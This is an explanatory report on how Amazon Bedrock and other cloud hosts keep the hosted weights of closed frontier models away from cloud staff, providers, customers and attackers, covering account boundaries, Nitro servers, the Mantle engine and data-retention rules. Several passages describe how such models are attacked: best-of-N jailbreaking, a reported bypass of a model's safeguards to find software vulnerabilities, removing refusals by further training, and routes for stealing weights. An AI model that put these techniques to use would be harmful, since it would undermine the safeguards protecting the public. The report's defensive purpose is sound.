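# How Amazon, Google and Microsoft isolate the frontier model weights they host for other companies

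## What does it mean to host another company's model, and who must be kept from the weights?

A large language model is stored as a set of files full of numbers, called weights. To produce them, a developer starts from random values and adjusts them, over a long and very expensive computation, until the model gives useful answers. The code that runs the model is small by comparison, and its general form is public knowledge. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can therefore run the model without paying the developer or following its usage rules, and can train it further, for instance to remove its refusals. The developer cannot revoke stolen weights as it could a stolen password.

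Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Others keep the weights private and sell access to the model's answers, as Anthropic does with Claude, OpenAI with its main GPT models, xAI with Grok and Meta with Muse Wonder. Copies of several of these closed models sit in data centres that their developers do not own. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power to other businesses, and they also sell access to closed models through Amazon Bedrock, Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry. Google's service used to be called Vertex AI, and Andrea Morange's *What Google Cloud announced in AI this month* dates the change to April 2026. When OpenAI brought its models to Amazon's cloud, it gave the commercial reason that customers can buy and use them through the security reviews, procurement and billing they already have in place.

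Hosting a model means keeping a copy of its weights on one's own machines and running it there for paying customers. The model provider is the company that developed the model and owns the weights, and the cloud host is the company whose data centres run it. These arrangements became more common in 2026. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, added Grok to Bedrock on 15 June (*Grok 4.3 from xAI now available in Amazon Bedrock*, 2026), and OpenAI announced on 21 October that its models were coming to Google Cloud. Each new arrangement can put a working copy of the weights on another set of machines, maintained by another staff.

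### Why the host needs the weights in readable form

The provider's copy of the weights is first stored in a cloud account, the unit in which a cloud company groups machines, storage and permissions. By default, nobody in one account can access what is in another. The host encrypts the stored file (encryption at rest), so someone who steals the disk can't read it without the key. A separate, closely guarded system called the key management service holds the key and checks every request for it against a list of permitted people and programs. When a server needs the weights, they are encrypted as they cross the network (encryption in transit), so someone tapping the cable can't read them either.

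The server at the other end is often a virtual machine, one of several that share a physical computer. A layer of software called the hypervisor divides the computer's processors and memory among the virtual machines and stops each one from reading another's memory. On ordinary hardware, the hypervisor itself can read all of their memory.

The host has to decrypt the weights to run a frontier model. To produce each token (a word or a piece of one), an accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) multiplies long lists of numbers by the weights, and encrypted weights would normally give useless results. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow to serve a frontier model. The host therefore needs a machine that can obtain the decryption key, and the accelerator's memory holds readable weights for as long as the service runs.

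Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, or weights, each stored in 8 bits (one byte). The weights take up 1 TB, or 1,000 GB. If each GPU has 288 GB of memory, the host must split them across at least four GPUs. Four GPUs have 1,152 GB in total, which leaves 152 GB for everything else, including the record of conversations in progress. At 16 bits per weight, the weights take up 2 TB and the host needs at least seven GPUs.

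Developers of closed models seldom publish parameter counts, so the trillion is a reasonable guess at the order of magnitude. Meta's Muse Spark Open, whose weights are public, has 816 billion parameters, according to *Muse Models by AI at Meta* in the model directory LLM Reference. It uses only 42 billion of them for any one token, but that does little to reduce what the host must load, because different tokens use different parts of the model and the server must keep every part ready. Claude in Microsoft's cloud runs on NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, and those have about the memory assumed here.

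Four GPUs would be enough to run one copy of the model, but a commercial service runs many copies, in more than one place. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* describes how Google's "global" address sends customers' Claude requests to any region with spare capacity, which can only work if those regions already have the weights. A stolen copy would still be small, since one terabyte fits on a portable drive and a 10-gigabit connection can carry it in under 14 minutes.

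Engineers call attempts to close this last gap "encryption in use". The name is a little loose, since the processor still works on unencrypted numbers, but the hardware stops the rest of the machine from reading them. The protected area, called a trusted execution environment, is meant to shut out even the hypervisor and the people who administer it.

To rely on such an area, a provider must know that a machine in someone else's building has one and is running the agreed software. A root of trust and attestation serve that purpose. A root of trust is a chip or unchangeable code that checks or records everything that starts after it. Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software a machine is running. A key management service can withhold the key to the weights until it receives a statement that matches an approved value. A match doesn't guarantee that the software is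 free of vulnerabilities.

### Four groups to keep out

Cloud staff are the closest to the weights because they patch the servers, replace failed parts and diagnose slow machines. An engineer allowed to log in to a serving machine for this work could copy the decrypted weight file. On ordinary hardware, a colleague who administers the hypervisor could read a virtual machine's memory without logging in to it.

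Customers send text and get text back without ever receiving the weights, but they share the host's software, and sometimes its hardware, with the model. A customer might send a request that exploits a bug in the serving program and makes it return memory it should not, or rent a virtual machine on the same cloud and break through the hypervisor into another customer's. Customers can also train an imitation of the model on its answers. Providers worry about this too, but isolating the weights does not prevent it, because copying the model's behaviour this way doesn't require access to them.

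Hosted weights also need guarding against the model provider's own staff. Their employer already has the weights, but the hosted copy sits outside the controls it has built around its internal copies. If an Anthropic or OpenAI engineer had a support login for debugging a slow deployment, that engineer could steal the hosted copy, and so could anyone who stole the login. Cloud hosts also have their own reason to shut the provider out, since the same machines handle customers' prompts.

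Outside attackers, whether criminals or a foreign intelligence service, have no access of their own and generally use someone else's. They might trick an administrator into giving up a password, then request the decryption key in the administrator's name. They might also plant malicious code in a software library that the serving machines load. Limits on staff access therefore matter even to a company that trusts its staff completely, because an attacker who takes over an administrator's account cannot use it to read the weights if the administrator has no way to read them.

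### Who operates the service

How many of these people start with access depends on who runs the model day to day. An operator is a person or automated system that administers the machines or the serving software. In cloud-operated hosting, the operators belong to the cloud host. In provider-operated hosting, the model provider runs its own model on rented cloud machines.

Amazon sells Claude through two products with different operators. AWS alone operates Bedrock and processes customers' data inside its own security boundary, according to *Build AI agents that scale*, an AWS guide for start-ups. Anthropic operates the other product, Claude Platform on AWS, which launched in May 2026. AWS supplies the login, the audit log and the bill, but customers' requests leave its boundary before they reach a model, so Amazon's role is closer to selling access than to hosting.

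Google Cloud also offers Claude in two versions, labeled "Google managed" and "Anthropic managed". The second became generally available in October 2026. Google's versions only partly resemble Amazon's pair because, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*, inference (running the model) for the Anthropic-managed version also takes place on Google Cloud. In Microsoft's cloud, Azure, Anthropic operates Claude whichever option the customer picks.

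Who owns the machines that hold the weights and who operates the service are thus separate questions, and a customer or regulator needs the answers to both. When the provider operates its model on a cloud host's machines, the host's staff no longer administer the serving software. But the host still owns the building and the hardware, and usually controls the hypervisor, so its staff could still reach the weights through those layers unless the hardware prevents it. The provider's staff can't be shut out of the hosted copy, because they run it. When the host operates the service instead, it can lock the provider out completely, but the provider has to trust the host's staff with its most valuable asset.

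The table gives the position in November 2026. For Azure it covers Claude only, although Azure has also offered GPT models since 2023.

| Model | Where customers get it | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Amazon Bedrock | AWS |
| Claude | Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic, outside AWS's security boundary |
| Claude | Google Cloud, "Google managed" | Google |
| Claude | Google Cloud, "Anthropic managed" | Anthropic, on Google's machines |
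| Claude | Microsoft Foundry, "Hosted on Azure" | Anthropic, on Microsoft's machines |
| Claude | Microsoft Foundry, "Hosted on Anthropic" | Anthropic, on its own infrastructure |
| GPT | Amazon Bedrock | AWS, by its general description of Bedrock |
| GPT | Google Cloud (preview) | Undisclosed |
| Grok | Amazon Bedrock | AWS, by its general description of Bedrock |
| Grok | Google Cloud | Undisclosed |
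| Muse Wonder | Google Cloud (preview) | Undisclosed |

Some of these entries have stronger evidence than others. Anthropic and the cloud providers state who operates Claude. For GPT and Grok on Bedrock, the entry relies on AWS's statement that it operates the whole service, and OpenAI's launch announcement does not name an operator. Google Cloud lists GPT, Grok and Muse as partner models offered through a "managed API", which means that customers don't manage the servers. The term doesn't specify whether Google's staff or the provider's do, so it is unclear whether Google holds these models' weights as it holds Claude's in the Google-managed version.

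Meta released Muse Wonder through its own service on 12 October 2026 (*Muse Wonder*, 2026), and by late November it was also on Google Cloud. Amazon Bedrock does not seem to offer it. In early November, the only Meta models listed in the European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Models at a glance* were from the older Llama family, though the selection can vary by region. Another Amazon service, SageMaker JumpStart, does offer one Muse model, the much smaller Muse Glimmer, which AWS announced on 27 August 2026. Meta has published Muse Glimmer's weights, so AWS does not need to keep them secret.

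### Promises about prompts and promises about weights

Cloud hosts publish a good deal about what happens to the text that customers send. These assurances do not cover the model weights, though a reader could easily assume they do.

A law firm that uses Claude Fable 5.1 on Bedrock may want to know whether Anthropic can read its prompts. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* says that AWS does not share prompts or answers with model providers, and that providers cannot enter the accounts in which Bedrock runs their models. Even if this is true without exception, it doesn't cover what an AWS engineer could do with Anthropic's weights. An engineer who had a way into a serving machine could copy the weights of Fable 5.1 to a drive without AWS breaking its promise to the law firm.

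Even if AWS made the weights impossible to copy, its staff might still read some of the firm's prompts. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and its employees may review whatever automated classifiers flag. Customers in one safeguards programme are exempt until the end of 2026. AWS does not pass the retained text to Anthropic, so "the provider cannot see your prompts" is true both here, where the weights are safe, and in the earlier case, where they are gone.

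Google Cloud makes a similar promise not to share prompts and responses with third parties for its partner models. No one could make that promise for Claude on Azure, because Microsoft names Anthropic as the data processor and Anthropic's staff may review content that its safety systems flag, which stays in Azure storage under the "Hosted on Azure" option, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. A customer who worries mainly about the model provider reading prompts will prefer Bedrock on this point, but that does not mean the weights are safer there.

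The two kinds of promise overlap in one place. An account that the provider cannot enter keeps the provider from seeing the prompts, and it also prevents the provider's employees from using a support login to take the hosted copy of the model. It does not make the weights any harder to reach for the host's own administrators, other customers or outside attackers.

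## How does Amazon Bedrock keep providers and customers away from the hosted copy?

Amazon does this mainly through its choice of whose cloud account the model sits in. The model provider hands its model to AWS, and AWS copies it into an account that AWS owns and the provider cannot enter. Bedrock runs the model there, takes in customers' requests and sends back answers. AWS calls this a model deployment account, and keeps one for each provider in every AWS Region where Bedrock operates. (A Region is a group of data centres in one area, such as Ireland or northern Virginia.)

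### A model's path from provider to customer

After a provider delivers a model, Bedrock makes a "deep copy" of the provider's inference and training software in the deployment account, according to AWS data-protection documentation quoted in *Amazon Bedrock*, an answer on the company's help forum. A deep copy duplicates the files instead of pointing to the originals, so the provider can't change the hosted version by editing its own files and has to deliver a new version to fix anything. The passage mentions only software, but the weights must be copied too, since the software can't produce an answer without them. AWS doesn't say how the files are transferred, who holds the encryption key or whether it deletes the delivered version after copying it.

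Once the copy is in place, Bedrock's service team runs it, and the provider can't even see its logs. Engineers normally diagnose a slow or failing service by logging in and reading its logs, so an Anthropic engineer investigating a problem with Claude on Bedrock presumably has to rely on whatever AWS's engineers pass on.

Customers use the model only through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. A request carries the customer's credential, the model's name and some text. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a hands-on test by a Japanese company that resells Claude, shows a response containing one sentence of text, a token count, the time taken and a reasoning field that was empty except for a signature. Neither the request nor the response gives the customer a login or a path to a file on the serving machine.

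Classmethod also found that Bedrock could send a US request for Claude Fable 5 to any of three Regions, so AWS must have kept the weights in at least three deployment accounts to serve American customers alone. The model was active in five Regions altogether.

Anthropic sells Fable 5 widely, but offers Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of vetted customers because of what it can do in hacking and biology. AWS (2026) describes Mythos 5 as the same model without Fable 5's safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and block dangerous ones. Someone who copied Fable 5's weights out of a deployment account would not get the classifiers, so they would in effect have Mythos 5.

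### From "escrow account" to "model deployment account"

An early version of the AWS documentation described the arrangement differently: "Each model provider has an escrow account that they upload their models to." A forum user quotes this passage in *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*, and it still appears in *AWS Bedrock*, a page that the software company Naviga wrote for its customers.

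The older text is more specific about permissions. It says Bedrock's inference account had permission to call the models in the escrow account, but the escrow account had no outbound permissions to Bedrock's accounts, where customers' requests arrived. The provider had no access to logs or prompts in this version either.

The two versions differ on what the provider may do. In the escrow wording, the provider uploads its model into the account, which implies that it can at least write files there. In the current wording, the provider delivers the model to AWS, AWS makes the copy, and the provider has no access to the account. The quotations don't show whether AWS redesigned the system or only described it better.

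The new name is more accurate. In escrow, a neutral third party holds something for two others and releases it on terms both have accepted. AWS runs the model, sells access to it and owns the account, so it is not a third party.

### What the account boundary can and cannot stop

One AWS account has no access to another's files unless the owner grants it. A login with full access to Anthropic's own accounts therefore gives no access to Bedrock's deployment account, whether it is used by an Anthropic employee or a thief. Likewise, an administrator with full control of a customer's AWS account, such as a bank's, has no permission to list, open or copy the files in the deployment account.

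This account boundary doesn't protect the files from AWS, which owns the account and controls its settings. An AWS employee with enough rights inside the deployment account could read the files or give someone else permission to read them. Protection against Amazon's staff has to come from other measures, chiefly its Nitro servers and Mantle serving software.

The boundary also does not stop a customer's request from exploiting a bug in the serving program, because that program already has permission to read the weights.

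The provider's own software is a less obvious risk. Anthropic's staff can't enter the deployment account, but code that Anthropic wrote runs there, next to the weights and the prompts. If an attacker broke into Anthropic and hid a few lines in the inference software before delivery, AWS would copy them in with the rest. The danger would then depend on whether a program in the account can send anything out. The escrow wording ruled out connections to Bedrock's other accounts, and AWS now states in a help article that communications with the model stay in its network. Both statements are reassuring, but neither fully rules out a route from the serving machines to the internet.

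### Fable 5 and the promise to keep prompts from providers

Until June 2026, AWS could tell customers that no provider saw their prompts, whichever Bedrock model they used. That changed on 9 June with the launch of Fable 5, which customers could use only after turning on a setting named "provider_data_share". AWS said in its launch post that Anthropic required human review and 30 days' retention of all prompts and outputs, and that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". According to the June version of AWS's *Data retention*, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 accepted only this setting, so customers could not choose a stricter one.

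AWS and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of where the text would go. AWS's shorter announcement, published the same day as the launch post, had Bedrock keeping customers' data "within AWS infrastructure". Anthropic told Bedrock customers much the same in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*: retained data stays in AWS. ("Covered Models" is Anthropic's name for the models to which its extra retention and access rules apply.)

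The sharpest criticism came from Securosis, a cloud-security research firm. Its *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* argued that regulated and European organisations had chosen Bedrock because it stood between them and the model's developer. Securosis said that with compulsory sharing, "The broker is now a passthrough", because Anthropic also had access to customers' data, and that customers would have to revise their contracts and privacy records. It also noted the conflicting accounts of where the data was stored, and suggested that both could be true if the text stayed in AWS's storage and Anthropic's reviewers read it there.

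Its other complaint was that AWS gave no advance notice of the sharing setting, which it released together with the models. Anyone holding the right key could apply the setting to a whole account with one command, before the security team had heard of it. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) adds that changes to the setting appeared in the audit log under a different source name from ordinary Bedrock activity, so they would not trigger existing alarms. AWS supplied a rule that let companies block sharing across all their accounts, but buried it in a subsection of the documentation.

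Securosis is right about the notice, because AWS could have published these controls before the launch. But older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 kept their previous terms, even in accounts that had turned sharing on, so Securosis goes too far when it describes Bedrock without its neutrality as Anthropic's own service with fewer features. It also overstates the change when it warns that US authorities could now demand the data from Anthropic under the CLOUD Act. That law reaches data American companies store abroad, so European customers already had that exposure through Amazon.

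Anthropic's reason for the rule was that some misuse shows up only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Each version may look like an ordinary failed attempt unless someone can examine them together. Anthropic gave espionage and data-extortion campaigns as larger examples. AWS repeated the argument in its launch post. Anthropic also said that by default none of its staff could read retained conversations, that a small approved group could open flagged ones, and that a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Three days after launch, Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers".

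The argument for keeping text for a while is good, because nobody can compare requests that the system has already discarded. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic in particular had to receive the requests, and that part of the arrangement soon changed.

By the autumn AWS had dropped the sharing requirement. In the November version of AWS's *Data retention*, Fable 5 instead requires a setting called "aws_review", under which AWS's own staff do the human review that Anthropic demands. AWS now labels the old setting "legacy", and customers who choose it no longer share anything. The page doesn't cover what Anthropic received, if anything, while sharing was required.

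So the promise about providers applies again, though some of AWS's pages are out of date. The help article on data sharing says that no human has access to inputs and outputs, which can't be right for Fable 5. The terms are milder for OpenAI's closed models. AWS keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag, again for up to 30 days, and describes automated checks without mentioning human review.

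AWS has also kept the option to start sharing customer content with providers again. Its documentation says it does not support such sharing "today". According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), which tracks changes to AWS's contract terms, the terms in early September still included an opt-in for customers to share their content with Anthropic for abuse detection. A customer who has left the old setting on has already given that permission, although AWS doesn't currently use it. AWS recommends switching to the new setting.

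These changes did not affect who could reach the weights, because neither sending text to Anthropic nor reviewing it at AWS gives anyone access to the model's files. The account boundary prevents Anthropic from retrieving prompts itself, but it has never prevented AWS from sending them to Anthropic.

### Whether the new rule applies in every Region and to Fable 5.2

AWS's general documentation lists Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and makes no exception for any Region. AWS publishes a separate edition for its European Sovereign Cloud, a group of European data centres that it runs apart from its other Regions. In that edition, the October text of *Data retention* has the same review rule but lists only Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, possibly because Anthropic didn't release Fable 5.2 until November.

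AWS also runs GovCloud, a pair of Regions for American government agencies and regulated companies. AWS (2026) announced Fable 5.1 there on 1 September and gave no separate retention rule. The same rule most likely applies in all Regions, though almost the only evidence for GovCloud is that AWS stated no exception.

It is less clear who, if anyone, reviews Mythos 5's traffic. AWS's June page listed it beside Fable 5 as a model that required sharing, but the November list of models that need human review contains no Mythos model. The general statement that Bedrock doesn't share content with providers should cover Mythos 5.

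The customer's own setting does vary by Region. A company that accepts human review in Virginia must also accept it in Tokyo before Bedrock will allow its Fable requests there. Classmethod seems to have run into this in July, when its request from Virginia worked but one from Tokyo failed with an error about the data retention setting. Classmethod couldn't identify the cause, but the error fits AWS's later explanation that each Region has its own setting. If Bedrock sends a request to another Region for processing, it stores the retained text there.

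AWS grants exemptions from retention for particular accounts and models "in coordination with the model provider". In October, AWS told customers on its European Sovereign Cloud page that Anthropic managed eligibility for Claude. Anthropic therefore has a say in what AWS stores in the deployment account, and about which customers, even though it can't see into that account.

### Who can switch off a hosted copy

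At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a US export-control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. The researchers did this by prompting the model, which requires no access to the weights. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

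Anthropic could turn the models off on its own service, but on Bedrock it had to ask AWS to do so. About four hours after the directive arrived, AWS posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all Regions. Pingoru, which tracks other companies' outages, reproduced the notice in *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Opus 4.8 and the other models kept running, so AWS could evidently disable one model without shutting down the provider's whole deployment account.

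The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic's staff can't enter the deployment accounts, so the company presumably had to deliver the classifier to AWS the same way it had delivered the model. Anthropic promised to restore access through the cloud companies "as quickly as possible", and Classmethod got an answer from Fable 5 on Bedrock on the afternoon of 1 July, Japanese time.

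Revoking access doesn't require deleting the weights, and neither AWS's notice nor Anthropic's statements mention deletion. The model could have returned quickly because the weights had stayed in AWS's accounts or because they were delivered again, since a terabyte can cross a fast connection in minutes. If the weights stayed, anyone at AWS who could read them before the order could still do so during the more than two weeks when no customer could use the model.

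One of the two launch Regions was Stockholm, which suggests that AWS had placed a working copy of the model in Sweden. In July, Classmethod listed the active Regions as Ireland, Tokyo and three American Regions, without Stockholm. AWS may have removed any copy it had there or only stopped offering the model from that Region.

In practice, the provider depends on AWS to turn off the hosted model. This caused no difficulty in June because AWS did what Anthropic asked within hours. If AWS had refused, or if an intruder had been secretly running the hosted copy, Anthropic could not have got into the account to stop it. AWS could also turn a model off without asking the provider, and a government could presumably send its order directly to the host.

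A provider that held the decryption key for its weights would keep some control over them. It could refuse to release the key the next time a server started, although servers already running would keep running with the weights in memory. AWS's description of model deployment accounts doesn't mention such an arrangement.

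## How does Amazon remove its own operators' access?

The account boundary can't keep AWS's own engineers out, so AWS relies on its server design, called the Nitro System, and on the design of Mantle, the software that runs models on Bedrock. Nitro gives the people who maintain the hardware no way to log in to a server or read its memory. Mantle removes the login that Bedrock's engineers would otherwise have.

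AWS needs both because Nitro stops Amazon's administrators from reading a rented machine's memory but doesn't restrict the renter. If a bank rents a virtual machine through Amazon EC2, the bank's administrators can log in and do almost anything, including read its memory. Bedrock runs on machines that AWS in effect rents from itself, so with Nitro alone, Bedrock's engineers would have the same powers as the bank's administrators.

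### The parts of a Nitro server

On AWS's older servers, the management software ran in a privileged virtual machine called Dom0, on the same processor as the customers' virtual machines. In this kind of design, an administrator who logs in to the privileged machine can usually access everything else on the server. According to AWS's *The Nitro System journey*, the company gradually moved Dom0's jobs out of it until every component had been replaced. It launched Nitro in 2017.

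Amazon moved most of those jobs to Nitro Cards. Each card is a small computer with its own processor and software, connected to the server's main board. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes separate cards for network traffic, for Amazon's network storage and for the disks inside the server. The cards encrypt stored data, and the unencrypted keys exist only in the cards' own memory, where neither AWS's staff nor any software on the main processor can reach them. A technician who removed a disk therefore couldn't read the data on it.

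The main card, the Nitro Controller, is the server's root of trust. It starts first and checks its own software in stages. If any of that software has changed, the controller can't decrypt the data it needs for the next stage, and AWS takes the server out of service before a customer can use it. The controller is also the only link between the server and the systems that manage EC2, so an attacker on the management network might try to corrupt its memory by sending it a malformed command. AWS says it has proved mathematically that no input can cause this type of memory error in the code that reads these commands.

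The Nitro Security Chip extends the controller's checks to the main board. It holds the main processors in reset until the controller has verified the board's firmware, the low-level code that a computer runs before its operating system. While the server is running, the chip intercepts attempts to write to the firmware. This matters most when a customer rents a whole server without a hypervisor, because that customer could otherwise plant code in the firmware that would still be there when the next customer rents the server.

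That leaves the Nitro hypervisor with little to do on the main processor beyond separating the virtual machines and assigning devices to them. It has no network software, no general-purpose file system and no shell, the command line administrators normally use to give instructions. AWS can replace the whole hypervisor while virtual machines keep running, so engineers don't need a login to update it. AWS engineer Anthony Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, contrasts it with typical commercial hypervisors, which give administrators full access. Nitro has no equivalent of the all-powerful "root" user.

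The hypervisor still controls the virtual machines' memory. Some trusted execution environments make such memory unreadable to the hypervisor, but Nitro doesn't. AWS has instead removed the ways a person could get the hypervisor to read it, so the protection depends on the hypervisor running the code that AWS describes. According to *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), AWS added a component called the Nitro Isolation Engine in 2026, with a machine-checked proof that it isolates virtual machines from each other.

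### How an engineer repairs a server

AWS says that even an operator with the highest privileges has only a limited set of administrative commands on a Nitro server. An AWS engineer who had to find out why a server running a frontier model kept losing network traffic would be restricted to those commands, rather than logging in and looking around as they would on an ordinary server.

*Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023) is the best public description of those commands. It comes from NCC Group, a British security firm that AWS hired to review the design. According to the review, an engineer first needs a token, a digital pass that expires quickly and works only for the commands and servers that the engineer's role allows. Quotas limit how many servers one person can affect in a given period. The server itself also checks the engineer's permissions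 before it acts. AWS logs every request immediately, including those it refuses, and monitors the log for unusual patterns.

AWS doesn't publish the full list of commands, but its documents mention starting, stopping, resetting and terminating virtual machines, and collecting performance data. Our engineer could therefore look at the server's error counts, stop the virtual machine and have the faulty part replaced. Bedrock would presumably restart the model on another server from a stored copy of the weights.

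None of the commands returns the contents of a customer's memory, and Redford and Kuan found none that reads customer content, moves it somewhere more accessible or weakens its protection. The engineer can't run a program of their choice or install a special patch on just the faulty server. Redford and Kuan's report also says that the design has no emergency procedure for bypassing these limits. Someone who stole the engineer's login could not use it to take the weights, but could shut down some servers. NCC Group compares the possible damage to a small hardware failure.

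Removing operator access means that AWS can't diagnose some faults on the server where they occur. In those rare cases, it works with the customer, at the customer's request, to reproduce the fault on separate debugging hardware. AWS admits this is less convenient. With Bedrock, the customer is another team at AWS, and a fault that appears only with a particular model might be hard to reproduce without that model. AWS doesn't say whether a provider's weights ever go onto the debugging hardware.

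Nitro's design also makes tampering easier to notice. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, Nitro's components wait for commands and never start communication themselves. The hypervisor waits for the controller, and the controller waits for EC2's management systems. Logs and performance figures stay on the server until those systems collect them. An outgoing connection from the hypervisor or the controller can therefore only mean a bug or a break-in, and AWS says it has set up EC2 to contain the problem and raise an alarm. On most networks, an intruder's connection can be hard to spot among thousands of legitimate ones.

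But the rule applies only to Nitro's own components. The virtual machines on the server communicate with the network constantly, and a program that serves a model has to send out its answers. Altering that program to send out the weights too would not break the rule.

### GPUs and Amazon's own chips

A running model's weights are mostly in the accelerators' memory, so a promise that covered only the main processor would do little to protect them. In April 2024 AWS said explicitly that its promise covers both, and that no Amazon employee has a mechanism to reach "data that customers send to a machine learning (ML) accelerator or GPU" (AWSInsider, 2024). The promise covers servers with Trainium and Inferentia, the AI chips that Amazon designs, and several kinds of GPU server. AWS has introduced newer machines since then, but it now says that every Nitro-based virtual machine has this protection.

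AWS protects accelerators the same way it protects the rest of the server. The hypervisor assigns each accelerator to a virtual machine, and nobody at AWS can log in to the hypervisor or the virtual machine's host to read what the accelerator holds. This claim is about access to the server's software and doesn't require the GPU to encrypt anything.

One of AWS's goals for AI is that the infrastructure operator has "no ability to access customer content and AI data", which includes model weights (AWS, 2024). AWS said Nitro already met this goal. Two further goals were to let customers block their own staff from accessing their data, and to encrypt the links between accelerators, which matters when a model is too big for one chip. AWS planned an encrypted path for its Trainium2 chip and for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, so the machines it had at the time presumably lacked one.

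This is AWS's clearest statement that its staff should be unable to reach model weights, but it assumes that the weights belong to a customer who rents the machine. For example, when a start-up runs its own model on EC2, AWS operates the infrastructure and the start-up controls everything above it. On Bedrock, AWS has both roles. Keeping infrastructure staff away from the weights is still useful there, but it does not establish what Bedrock's own staff can do.

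### Mantle, the engine behind Bedrock

AWS removes its operators' access with Mantle, an inference engine it announced in December 2025. An inference engine loads models onto accelerators and runs customers' requests through them. Mantle's lead engineer, Liguori, had written about Nitro two years earlier. His AWS post, *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, begins with the rules that already applied across AWS. Operators could enter only the systems they needed for a task, and only for as long as they needed them, and AWS logged and audited any access to customer data. These rules are sensible, but they assume that engineers will sometimes have a reason to enter.

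Mantle has no login for engineers. AWS left out SSH, the standard program for controlling a distant server, and Session Manager, its own equivalent. It also left out serial consoles, which give an engineer a text connection to a machine even when its network has failed. Ordinary EC2 customers can use serial consoles, so Bedrock's team chose to omit them and Nitro did not require it. AWS instead administers the machines through automated systems and restricted commands. Every update to the inference software needs a valid signature before AWS can deploy it.

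AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* gives customers similar advice. It recommends building a machine image (the template from which a virtual machine starts) that contains only trusted software and has no interactive login. It also recommends making the image's storage read-only, putting a firewall inside it and allowing administration only through logged commands. Before September 2025, customers could set up a machine this way but could not check that a particular machine had that configuration, as AWS (2025) acknowledged when it launched attestation for EC2.

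Mantle uses the same attestation. A Nitro component called NitroTPM provides signed measurements of the software in the parts of Mantle that handle weights and process prompts. A machine with an extra login program would produce different measurements, so AWS could withhold the key to the weights from it, though the post doesn't say whether AWS does this.

AWS took some time to say plainly which models run on Mantle. In June 2026, when it announced that some models had approval for sensitive US government work, AWS (2026) described three families as powered by Mantle: OpenAI's GPT, its open-weight GPT OSS and NVIDIA's Nemotron. Around the same time, AWS's *Run NVIDIA Nemotron and OpenAI GPT OSS models on Amazon Bedrock* explained that the Mantle engine is separate from "bedrock-mantle", one of the two addresses to which customers send Bedrock requests. Requests sent to the other address,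 "bedrock-runtime", can also reach Mantle.

AWS's current documentation, *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, states that both addresses lead to the same Mantle engine and that all Bedrock models therefore have zero operator access. This must include Claude and Grok as well as the GPT models. AWS doesn't say when it moved its older models to Mantle, so the claim may not hold for the whole time Bedrock has hosted Claude.

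### What the promise says about weights

AWS defines zero operator access more narrowly than the name suggests. In the summary on its blog, AWS says the design removes any technical means for its operators "to access customer data", and Liguori's examples of such data are prompts and the model's answers. He promises that no operator from AWS, the customer or the model provider can see them, but he makes no such promise about weights.

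Other descriptions follow the same pattern. *AWS Sovereign Cloud*, by Fröhlich and Söldner in the German technology press, described the promise as covering inputs and outputs. When GPT-5.6 came to Bedrock in July 2026, Amazon (2026) advertised "zero operator access at the chip" without explaining the phrase. A month later, it introduced two cybersecurity models from OpenAI and said that nobody could access customers' prompts or outputs. It didn't mention the weights, though the weights of a model trained for hacking are presumably at least as sensitive as the prompts.

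AWS has made two weaker statements about weights. Liguori said that the services handling them have attestation. Just before Fable 5 returned to Bedrock, Amy Herzog, AWS's chief information security officer, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that AWS had launched Mantle with "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights". Neither said that no AWS employee can obtain a copy. Wilson comes closer with a slide that reads "Inference must happen without exposing inputs or model weights to operators", but lists this as a challenge of AI, not as something AWS has proved.

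AWS's public contract has a similar gap. In the May 2026 version of its service terms, AWS promises that its personnel have no technical means to read, copy or extract "Your Content" on a Nitro machine. That should protect the weights of a company that runs its own model on rented EC2 machines. It is less clear whether the promise covers Claude on Bedrock, because those machines are in AWS's own account. Anthropic could argue that its model is content it gave AWS to host. AWS also has unpublished agreements with the model providers, which may contain much stronger terms.

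On the serving machine itself, I would not expect the difference in wording to matter much.

Weights and prompts sit in the same memory, so an engineer who can't log in can't copy either. This lack of access gives a provider a better reason for confidence than anything AWS has said about weights.

Most prompts exist on Bedrock only briefly, but weights arrive as files that AWS copies, stores and prepares for its hardware away from the serving machine. To run a model on Trainium, for instance, engineers have to compile it into instructions for that chip and test the result. AWS doesn't say who can read the weights in storage or during this work, or whether the machines used for the work also lack a login.

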